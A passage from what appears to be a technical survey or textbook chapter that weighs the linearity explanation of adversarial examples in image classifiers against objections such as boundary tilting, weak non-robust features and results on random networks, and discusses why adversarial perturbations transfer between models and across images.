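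The number of pieces alone does not support so strong a conclusion, because a curve made of a thousand short segments can be almost straight if each has nearly the same slope as the last. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250%, so the original gradient was a poor approximation of the later ones.

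Even so, the original gradient could still have been useful to the attacker. As the image moves along η, only the part of the gradient in that direction affects the loss. Suppose that this part stays the same but the gradient gains a perpendicular part 2.5 times as long as the whole original gradient. The difference is then 250%, yet the loss rises exactly as FGSM predicts. The measurement therefore rules out strict linearity and is evidence against a nearly constant gradient, but it is consistent with a weaker version of the explanation, in which the gradient only has to remain useful in the direction of the attack.

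Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found better agreement with the straight-line approximation for smaller image changes. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks with different types and strengths of regularisation, then attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range, or a little over one brightness level. When they plotted the networks' vulnerability against the average size of their input gradients, the points fell almost on a single curve, regardless of the training method. So for changes this small, the slope at the original image predicts much of a network's vulnerability, even to PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step.

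However, the budget was only about a sixth of the 8/255 commonly used for CIFAR-10, and the linear approximation gets worse with distance. Mądry and colleagues reported that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those found by PGD. As the budget grew, PGD's perturbations became less aligned with the original gradient, and some had a negative dot product with it. Linearity around the original image cannot explain those adversarial examples, because the linear approximation predicted that their perturbations would lower the loss, when they actually raised it.

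### Radial basis functions and ensembles

If linearity causes the weakness, a model that responds less linearly should resist attacks better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a shallow RBF network. In its simplest form, the score for a class is

exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the central point of the class and β controls how quickly the score falls with distance from it. Under FGSM, this network still mislabelled 55.4% of the MNIST digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues described RBF networks as "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled.

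This is a much weaker property than classifying the altered digits correctly. A system could use the low confidence to reject suspicious inputs, but an attacker who only wanted to prevent recognition would still succeed. The labels can also be as easy to change as those of a linear classifier. If every class has one central point and the same β, the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre, so the boundary between any two classes is flat and the nonlinearity affects only the confidence.

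FGSM is also a poor test of an RBF network. It relies on the original gradient remaining useful over the whole step, but an RBF network is designed to respond differently as distance changes. An attack that recomputes the gradient might find confident errors that one large step misses. The result therefore supports the claim that nonlinear units can limit overconfidence under FGSM, but it does not show that they resist stronger attacks.

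The experiment with twelve maxout networks tested a different explanation, that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. The networks differed only in the random numbers used for initial weights, the order of the training data and dropout, which switches off units at random during training. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, slightly above the 89.4% reported for a single network. It still misclassified 87.9% when the attack targeted just one member.

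If the twelve networks had unrelated gradients of similar size, averaging the networks would have shortened the gradient by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and an attack on one member would have had little effect on the rest. The results rule out weaknesses specific to individual networks as the main cause. Nearly linear networks with similar weights should produce these results, since the average of linear functions is also linear. But any weakness the networks share would survive averaging, whether it comes from linearity or the training data, so this experiment cannot distinguish the linearity explanation from others that involve a common cause.

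### Easy to train, easy to perturb

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded more broadly that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". Networks learn by backpropagation, which multiplies the derivatives of successive layers to work out how each weight should change. An active ReLU has a derivative of 1, so it passes the training signal on in full. A sigmoid unit's derivative is at most 0.25, and falls below 0.01 once its input reaches 5. Sigmoid units in this flat range block small changes to the image, which helps against an attack, but they also block the training signal that earlier layers need.

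Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the choice of initial weights. Smaller weights would shrink the input gradient but also weaken the signal at every layer. For example, halving all the weights in a ten-layer ReLU network without constant terms divides its output by 1,024. Developers choose larger weights to prevent this, and the resulting gradients leave the network vulnerable from the start.

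The direct evidence from 2014 is limited. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but gave no figures for them. They reported that every model nonlinear enough to resist adversarial changes had a high error rate on its training data when trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. They suggested that better optimisation methods might one day remove this conflict.

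"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks are capable of resisting attacks. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can approximate essentially any continuous function, so it can keep its output constant around each training image while still giving different outputs for different images, which a linear model cannot do. However, ordinary training rewards only correct answers on the training images, not constant answers around them.

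Later experiments weaken the claim that resistance requires units that are hard to train. Mądry and colleagues trained ordinary networks on PGD examples with stochastic gradient descent, and the larger networks became substantially more robust. But some small networks that learned to classify clean images under ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

Networks trained to resist attacks also turned out to be no less linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in these networks, whether they were trained with PGD or with a method that bounds the effect of all permitted changes.

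## Objections to the linearity explanation

Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to attack without making them less linear, which is hard to explain if linearity is the cause of adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin had already raised other objections in 2016, using linear classifiers because their distances to the decision boundary are easy to calculate. They argued that larger images do not make the problem worse, that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, and that the adversarial examples of linear classifiers look very different from those of deep networks.

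### Do larger images make attacks easier?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation η that changes each of n pixels by ε can shift a score w·x by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. Tanay and Griffin replied that if the pixels and weights keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the score w·x and the shift w·η both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same.

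To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, and added a little random noise to both versions. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes, on each version. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of the digits. Moving every small digit towards the boundary by an L2 distance of 4.6 made the first SVM misclassify 99% of them. The large digits had to be moved by 31 for the same error rate. Dividing these distances by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels reduced the change per pixel by only about 6%.

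Interpolation adds pixels but no information, whereas a real high-resolution photograph contains detail that a small one lacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues covered the second case by shrinking high-resolution images to different sizes. For each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust of their 16 models on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the required mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images, where the task was to identify the generator. Its square root, the typical change per pixel value, fell by factors of about 2.4 and more than 4.5. They leave open whether the cause lies in the images or in the design of the networks.

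Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also enlarged images without adding information, by copying pixels, yet their convolutional networks did become more vulnerable. The results probably differ because the two kinds of classifier distribute their weights differently. Suppose that each pixel becomes k identical copies. SVM training penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when each copy gets 1/k of the original weight. The sum of the absolute weights then stays the same, so an attacker needs the same change per pixel. A network's initial weights shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, which causes the √n growth described earlier.

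Ordinary training does not seem to undo this growth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger input gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap also grew in proportion to √n. They suggest that, away from the training images, networks may return to something like their initial, random behaviour. Networks trained against PGD behaved as if they first shrank the enlarged images back to 32 pixels per side. On real ImageNet photographs, PGD training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at the original resolution than on shrunken copies, so extra pixels can help a network trained to use them robustly.

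### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin's second objection uses two artificial classes of images, each 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it classified new images perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left and roughly equal on the right.

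To change this classifier's answer, an attacker has to turn the right half of the image from black or white to mid-grey. At the boundary, the image also looks halfway between the classes to a person, and past the boundary it looks more like the other class. The classifier has no adversarial examples, although it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

The strength of this objection depends on the version of the linearity explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a linear model "can have adversarial examples" if it has enough inputs, which is compatible with some linear models having none. But they also called linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", and the black and white images are a counterexample to that claim if we take it literally. They don't refute the weaker version, but we can't use that version to predict which linear classifiers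 will be fragile.

The third objection is that the changes that fool simple linear models look different from those that fool deep networks. The change of 0.164 per pixel in the MNIST experiment is about 42 brightness levels, which is easy to see, while changes averaging less than two levels could fool AlexNet. The MNIST changes also have a recognisable shape, roughly the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the change that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon looks like random noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the failure of simple linear models under visible changes does little to explain why far more sophisticated models fail under invisible ones.

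However, this comparison varies the dataset as well as the classifier. When Szegedy and colleagues attacked linear and deep classifiers on MNIST alone, both types required almost the same average distortion. Most of the difference in visibility may therefore come from the images. The difference in appearance is harder to dismiss, but Tanay and Griffin's own later experiments produced linear classifiers that could be fooled by barely visible, noise-like changes.

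### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data. They measured the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer mean image. Its boundary lies midway between the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. The deviation angle, δ, is the angle between this line and the weight vector of the classifier being studied.

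If the tilted boundary still passes through the midpoint, its distance from either mean image is

½‖i − j‖ cos δ

where i and j are the two mean images. The distance is greatest when δ is zero and shrinks towards zero as δ approaches a right angle.

One might expect such a tilt to ruin the classifier's accuracy, but it need not if the data vary very little in the direction of the tilt. Suppose that the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 along one direction and 10⁻⁶ along another, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction. The share of inputs that change label is

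(1/π) [arctan(0.001 tan 81°) − arctan(0.001 tan 9°)] ≈ 0.2%

where 0.001 is the ratio of the standard deviations. A typical input's distance to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt, which falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The boundary has moved about six times closer, but a test set would show almost no difference.

Tanay and Griffin tested whether training produces such tilts by varying the strength of an SVM's regularisation, which discourages it from using large weights to fit every training example. The table gives the deviation angles they measured. The last column applies the cosine formula, assuming that the boundary passes midway between the means.

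| Data | Training | Angle as a share of a right angle | Distance from mean to boundary, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3s and 7s | Strongest regularisation | 0.048 | 99.7% |
| MNIST 3s and 7s | Weakest regularisation | 0.92 | 12.5% |
| MNIST 3s and 7s | Each pixel rescaled to a common variance | 0.95 | 7.8% |
| Black and white halves, 5% corrupted | With regularisation | 0.032 | 99.9% |
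| Black and white halves, 5% corrupted | No regularisation | 0.97 | 4.7% |

On MNIST, the strongly regularised weights resembled the difference between the average digits, while the weakly regularised ones looked like noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate regularisation strength. Weakening the regularisation further brought training error close to zero but raised test error, the usual sign of overfitting.

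For the last two rows, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black and white images in each class with pure noise, so even the best possible classifier would misclassify 2.5% of new images. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all the corrupted training images by using chance differences in their pixels. Its boundary tilted almost to a right angle, and the changes that fooled it were barely perceptible and looked like noise, as with GoogLeNet. This weakens the objection about appearance, because the contrast Tanay and Griffin drew between linear and deep classifiers also occurs between two linear ones.

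They then suggested that overfitting causes the adversarial examples of deep networks through a nonlinear version of boundary tilting, but they did not test this on a deep network. They also showed that a strongly tilted boundary can still generalise well. Rescaling each MNIST pixel to a common variance slightly reduced the SVM's test error, to 1.2%, but increased the tilt to 0.95 of a right angle. A related method, which rescales the data's main directions of variation, gave a test error of 1.5% and a tilt indistinguishable from a right angle. Changes of length about 10⁻¹⁸ were then enough to alter the label.

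### The distance to a linear boundary

The objection about image size has a precise answer for linear classifiers. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

where b is a constant that the classifier adds to the score. For the L2 distance, the denominator is ‖w‖₂ instead.

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula. The numerator adds up the pixels' contributions, so those that favour opposite classes cancel out, while the denominator adds up the absolute weights, which cannot cancel. Enlarging an MNIST digit by interpolation multiplies both sums by about the same factor if the weights keep their size, so the L∞ distance barely changes. For the black and white images, suppose the weight is 1 on each of the 5,000 pixels on the right and zero elsewhere. The score is then 2,500 from the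 boundary, so the L∞ distance is 2,500/5,000, or half the brightness range.

Tanay and Griffin measured distances in L2, but this does not affect the argument. To allow the same change per pixel, the L2 budget must grow in proportion to √n, where n is the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, with this scaling, the dependence on n is the same in both norms. The number of pixels matters when a classifier has to combine many inputs that are each only weakly related to the class.

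### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this kind. Each input belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with a probability of, say, 95% and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

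With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as y only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses its sign is 99.87% accurate.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature towards the other class by 0.06, which is only 6% of the feature's standard deviation. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the average by 0.0006 and have almost no effect on accuracy.

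In this model, dimension matters in the way Goodfellow and colleagues suggested. Keeping the accuracy at 99.87% with d features requires η to equal 3/√d, so the attacker's budget of 2η is 0.6 with 100 features, 0.06 with 10,000 and 0.006 with a million. With more features, each one can be weaker without loss of accuracy, so a smaller change is enough to reverse them all.

Linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable in this model, because a classifier that uses only the strong feature is also linear, and its accuracy stays at 95% under any L∞ budget below 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that an SVM trained on unlimited data relies on the weak features instead. If η is at least 4/√d, its accuracy is above 99% on clean inputs and below 1% under attack with a budget of 2η. Overfitting cannot explain this drop, because the SVM was trained on the whole distribution. When the same kind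 of SVM is trained against the attack, it uses the strong feature.

A nonlinear classifier would do no better. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the strong feature is 95% reliable, any classifier with an error rate of e on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e under this attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit comes from the data and the assumption that the attack leaves the true class unchanged. That assumption is debatable here, because the altered weak features look exactly like those of the other class. For photographs, the justification is that people do not rely on such features and still see the same object.

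On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives some weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the class, while a robust one ignores pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. Some weak correlations in a limited training set are due to chance, so overfitting can add to the vulnerability without being its only source.

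Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in CIFAR-10 networks. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but it made the networks much less robust. The last few percentage points of accuracy came with considerably larger gradients.

### Fragile where a better classifier exists

In the weak-features model, no accurate classifier can be robust. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) study cases where an accurate classifier can be robust. They take d random points in d dimensions and give each its own class. A classifier that picks the nearest point can withstand any change shorter than about √(d/2), or about 71 when d = 10,000. They compare it with a network that outputs exactly 1 for a point's own class and 0 for all the others. A change whose length doesn't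 grow with d can fool this network.

The score for one class must be zero at the d − 1 points of the other classes, so if the network is linear, that class's weight vector must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one possible direction. The class's own point has a length of about √d, but its component along that direction is typically only about 1. An attacker can bring the score down to zero by removing this component, which changes the point very little. As with Tanay and Griffin's unregularised SVM, fitting every training point forces the weights into a direction in which the classes barely differ.

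Gao and colleagues use this example to argue that the difference between random and chosen changes cannot explain why networks are so fragile. Both classifiers withstand random changes about √d times larger than worst-case ones, but the nearest-point classifier is far more robust in absolute terms. They attribute fragility more to the direction of the gradient than to its size. The example relies on strong assumptions, with one training point per class and outputs of exactly 0 or 1, but Gao and colleagues extend the analysis to nonlinear networks and larger sets of points.

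### What the theorems on random networks assume

The theorems on networks with random weights start from a linear function. In d dimensions, a random weight vector of length 1 is almost perpendicular to any given input, so the function's output for an input of length √d is about 1 in size. A step of length about 1 along the weight vector changes the output's sign, and is only about 1/√d as long as the input.

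Extending this to a nonlinear network requires showing that the gradient hardly changes over such a step. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that gradient descent finds adversarial examples on random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* covers two-layer ReLU networks with more hidden units than inputs, as long as the number of hidden units does not grow almost exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Around a typical input of length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1, and the gradient stays nearly constant over distances much smaller than √d. One step of constant length is therefore enough to find an adversarial example. Relative to the length of the input, this step is 1/√d times a constant that the theorem does not specify. For CIFAR-10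 images, which have 3,072 input values, 1/√d is about 1.8%.

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but in a wide random network the combined effect of these jumps is small. Such a network can therefore have many linear pieces and still be almost linear over the length of an attack. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* extends the two-layer result to other activations and proves that the required change shrinks towards zero relative to the input as the network's width and the number of inputs grow.

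*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* covers deeper networks, but only if the depth is fixed and no layer is too narrow. The bound on the size of the change to the input weakens as depth increases. Random weights do not make every architecture fragile, because if the depth grows as a high enough power of the number of inputs, a random network computes an almost constant function and adversarial examples are unlikely.

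The theorems are harder to apply to trained networks. A random network's scores are small because its gradient has no particular relation to the input, and training should change this. The multi-layer paper leaves open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's gradient measurements suggest that their networks did not.

Researchers have also proved that some trained networks are fragile. Gao and colleagues describe a theorem by Vardi and colleagues (2022) that shows a trained two-layer ReLU network can be fragile even though a robust network exists for the same task. The theorem assumes that the training points are nearly perpendicular to one another. Frei and colleagues (2023) extended it to clusters of points with nearly perpendicular centres, and Melamed and colleagues (2023) proved a result for two-layer networks trained on data from a low-dimensional manifold.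 Deep networks trained on photographs are still far from meeting these assumptions.

### Slope and local linearity

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "linear" for two different properties. One is the slope, which for an L∞ attack is ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, where ℓ is the loss. The other is local linearity, or how closely the loss follows a straight-line approximation near the image. We can measure departures from it by the linearity error

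γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ now stands for the change to the image, and the maximum is over all changes within the budget. A function can be steep with no linearity error, or flat at x with a large one.

From the definition, the greatest rise in the loss within the budget is at most

ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ

Suppose ε is 8/255. When γ is zero, the loss can rise by 3.1 if the slope is 100 and by 0.31 if the slope is 10. With a slope of 10 and γ = 3, FGSM's straight-line prediction is still 0.31, but the loss might rise by as much as 3.3. The network with a slope of 100 is fragile because its loss is steep, while the one with γ = 3 may be fragile because its loss curves upwards away from the image, which a one-step attack can miss.

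The slope is also meaningful only relative to the margin by which the correct class leads. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes their gradients ten times larger without moving the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary is exactly the margin divided by the size of the slope.

For small perturbations, the size of the input gradient seems to account for most of the vulnerability. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, penalising it achieved about the same balance between accuracy and vulnerability as training on adversarial examples, including PGD examples. The penalty worked almost equally well with the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient.

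A penalty on slope alone can fail at larger perturbation budgets, because the loss may become flat at the training images but still rise steeply a short distance away. This is a form of gradient masking, which adversarial training with one-step attacks can also produce. A defence therefore also has to control the linearity error, which is the gap between the loss and its linear approximation around each image.

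Robust networks are more locally linear than ordinary ones, but they should be less so if too much local linearity caused adversarial examples. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust networks have fewer linear pieces around images, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes decision boundaries flatter.

### Why a nearly linear loss protects a network

There is a simple reason why local linearity should help. Cross-entropy loss cannot be negative. Take a step of ε that, according to the straight-line approximation, lowers the loss by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. The actual loss after this step must still be at least zero, so

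ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ

Combining this with the earlier bound, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the loss anywhere within the budget is at most

2ℓ(x) + 2γ

For example, if the loss on the clean image is 0.1 and γ is also 0.1, no permitted change can raise the loss above 0.4. The correct class still has a probability of at least 67%, so the prediction cannot change. A network is therefore robust on an image if it classifies that image confidently and its loss is nearly linear for all changes within the budget.

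This need not contradict the linearity explanation, because a model with linear scores usually has a loss that is far from linear. In the logistic regression example from the previous section, the score is perfectly linear, yet the attack raised the loss by 1.46 more than the straight-line approximation predicted. That difference is the linearity error. It arises because the loss is nearly flat while the classifier is confidently right and becomes steep once the classifier is wrong. The same model can therefore be too linear in its scores and too nonlinear in its loss.

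Two training methods aim to make the loss more nearly linear around each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) penalise its curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. Qin and colleagues (2019) penalise the linearity error itself. The two quantities are closely related because the linearity error cannot exceed the L2 length of the change multiplied by the largest difference between the gradient at x and the gradient at any point within that distance. These penalties alter the loss's shape directly, whereas comparing finished networks shows only that robustness and local linearity occur together. If a nearly linear loss caused adversarial examples, the penalties would make networks more fragile, yet both groups proposed them as defences.

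For an image with low clean loss, reducing γ also forces the slope down, by the inequality above, so we cannot attribute any gain in robustness to local linearity alone. The true γ is also as hard to compute as the worst-case attack. A search for the largest linearity error may miss a point where the error is larger, so a low measured γ does not guarantee robustness.

### What "too linear" can still mean

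The linearity explanation remains useful as a claim about how scores respond to small changes. A linear classifier on MNIST is too linear in the sense that its score changes in proportion to any change in a pixel, however small, whereas a nonlinear classifier can ignore small changes. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a nonlinear classifier could first round each pixel to the closer of the two. Changing a black pixel by 0.25 of the brightness range would then have no effect on its score, while a linear classifier's score would still reflect the full change.

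Whether such a threshold exists depends on the data. In the weak-features model, the two class means differ by only 0.06 on each feature, while the standard deviation is 1, so no rounding rule could remove the attack and keep the evidence the classifier needs. Photographs have no obvious threshold either, since their pixels span the full brightness range. This may be one reason Mądry and colleagues achieved about twice as much robust accuracy on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbation budget was almost ten times as large on MNIST.

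## Why one perturbation fools many images and many models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer, and it helps test the two early explanations. If errors lay in tiny pockets peculiar to each network, a change designed for one would work little better than random noise on another. The same change should fool many networks, and perhaps work on many images, if networks trained for the same task are sensitive to similar directions in input space.

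### Networks trained on different halves of MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, A and B. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each half, and another with layers of 123 and 456 units on half A. For each network, they altered every test digit by the smallest amount they could find that made the network misclassify it, then showed the altered digits to the other networks. They repeated the test after enlarging the changes to 0.1 per pixel, about 60% larger than before.

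| Network attacked | Network tested | Errors at minimum distortion | Errors at 0.1 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, half A | 123-456, half A | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, half A | 100-100, half A | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100, half A | 100-100, half B | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456, half A | 100-100, half B | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, half B | 100-100, half A | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100, half B | 123-456, half A | 8.2% | 50% |

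Gaussian noise of about the same size left every network's error rate below 3%, barely above the 2% on unaltered digits. At minimum distortion, adversarial examples therefore transferred only weakly between the two halves, though they still caused more errors than noise did. At a distortion of 0.1 per pixel, they caused eight to eighteen times as many errors as noise.

Poor transfer at minimum distortion is only weak evidence for pockets. The smallest successful change stops just past the boundary of the network under attack, so it fails against any network whose boundary is slightly farther away in that direction. Suppose two networks have flat boundaries at the same distance from an image, with an angle θ between their weight vectors. A change that follows one network's weights must be 1/cos θ times the minimum length to cross the other's boundary. A change 60% longer than the minimum is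 therefore enough for angles up to about 51 degrees. If the weight vectors were unrelated, the change would typically have to be about 28 times the minimum length, the same factor as for random noise.

Networks trained on the same half of the data shared far more errors than networks trained on different halves. Some of the shared weakness therefore seems to come from chance patterns in one half's 30,000 images, and the rest must come from patterns that both halves contain.

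### Do deep networks resemble a linear classifier?

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, transfer follows from the linearity explanation. A change raises a nearly linear loss if it has a positive dot product with the gradient and is large enough, so it does not have to match each network's gradient exactly. But this does not explain why networks often assign the same wrong class. To explain that, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same training set. A linear classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so networks that resemble it would make the same mistakes.

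To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network on MNIST and showed them to a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. Of the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave 54.6% the same wrong label, and the RBF network 16.0%. These rates differ largely because the RBF network made fewer errors on these images. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. These figures imply that about 65% of the examples fooled the softmax classifier and about 29% the RBF network.

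If the nine wrong digits were equally likely, two models would agree by chance only 11% of the time. But some digits resemble each other, so almost any classifier is more likely to mistake an altered "4" for a "9" than for a "0". Such resemblances may explain part of the RBF network's 54.3%, so the 30-point gap between the two models is better evidence than the 84.6% alone.

The RBF network is also an imperfect comparison. It agreed with the softmax classifier on 53.6% of their shared errors, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. The experiment therefore supports the idea of a shared linear component but does not measure its size. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer.

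The 2013 results are harder to reconcile with a close resemblance between deep networks and linear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified only 2% of the adversarial examples made for their most accurate linear classifier. The changes in these examples were slightly larger on average than the changes that fool the deep network when designed for it. The linear classifier misclassified 28.9% of the examples made for the deep network, compared with 6.7% of unaltered images. Examples made for two linear classifiers with stronger weight decay did fool the deep network 36% and 48% of the time, but those changes were larger still, so we can't tell whether their direction or their size made the difference.

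In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved MNIST 3s and 7s towards the other class along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, a direction they could compute without attacking any model. The change had an L2 length of 4, or 0.14 per pixel, and left a faint trace of the other digit in some images.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
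|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that such a shift transfers under two conditions. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier applied to the earlier layers' outputs. Its weights must align with the difference between the classes' average outputs from those earlier layers, and the earlier layers must roughly preserve the direction of the shift. All four models met the condition on the weights, but the convolutional network did not preserve the direction well enough for the theorem to apply. A shared linear direction therefore explains many errors in the simpler models, but fewer in the convolutional one.

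### One perturbation for most of ImageNet

A single change can also fool a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such changes from 10,000 ImageNet training images. Their algorithm starts with no change and goes through the images one by one. If the current change doesn't alter the network's label for an image, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that takes the image to the decision boundary, then brings the total back within the size limit. It keeps going through the images until the change fools the network on enough of them.

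With an L∞ budget of ten brightness levels, the resulting changes altered the predicted label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. Changes computed for one of the six networks also altered 39% to 74% of the labels when applied to another. The change computed for VGG-19 altered more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

If adversarial examples lay in scattered low-probability pockets, one perturbation could fool tens of thousands of unrelated photographs only if each had a pocket at the same displacement, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. A shared perturbation follows more naturally from the linearity explanation, because in a two-class linear classifier the same direction leads to the boundary from every image of a class. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued that direction matters more than position.

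For each of many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of the smallest change that reached the decision boundary of CaffeNet, a deep network. Most of these directions lay close to a small subspace of the input space. A random change with an L2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image on the 0 to 255 scale, altered only 10% of the labels. A random change of the same length within a 100-dimensional subspace, computed from other images' directions, altered 38%. The universal perturbation altered 85%.

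In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, these directions would span at most 999 of the roughly 150,000 dimensions. The small subspace is therefore consistent with nearly linear behaviour, but it does not establish that the network is linear, because a boundary that curves in similar ways near many images could also produce it.

### How much two networks share

Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between the decision boundaries of different MNIST models. In the direction of an attack, a fully connected network's boundary was 1.64 away from the input on average, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or farther. A change about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore often fool both, which is consistent with the sharp rise in transfer when Szegedy and colleagues lengthened their changes. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions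 and in the direction of the nearest test digit from another class, so the similarity is not limited to the directions that attacks use.

They also estimated how many directions an attacker can use against both networks. If the loss is linear and a step of length d along the gradient is just enough to fool a network, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can choose up to (ε/d)² mutually orthogonal directions, each with an equal component along the gradient. If d is 1 and ε is 5, there are up to 25. Paiton and colleagues' search would find far fewer in this case, because its first direction lies along the gradient and directions orthogonal to it don't change the loss.

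With a perturbation budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions that fooled a fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. Random combinations of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, but only about two fooled both networks. The budget is equivalent to 0.18 per pixel, about three times the minimum distortion in the 2013 experiments. A smaller budget would yield fewer directions.

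Adversarial examples do not always transfer between two models, even when both are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model on images of 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of the adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel alone indicates the class, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values. Both models were still easy to fool, but the adversarial examples no longer transferred. The linear model was vulnerable to the usual attack, and the quadratic model to flipping the sign of both central pixels. The experiment suggests that transfer depends on whether two models have learned the same patterns.

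### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these shared patterns are real properties of the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it remains correlated after the worst permitted change to each image. The ten thousand weak features in the earlier example by Tsipras and colleagues are useful but non-robust.

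Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain information about the class they imitate:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Add a small adversarial change that makes the classifier predict the new class.
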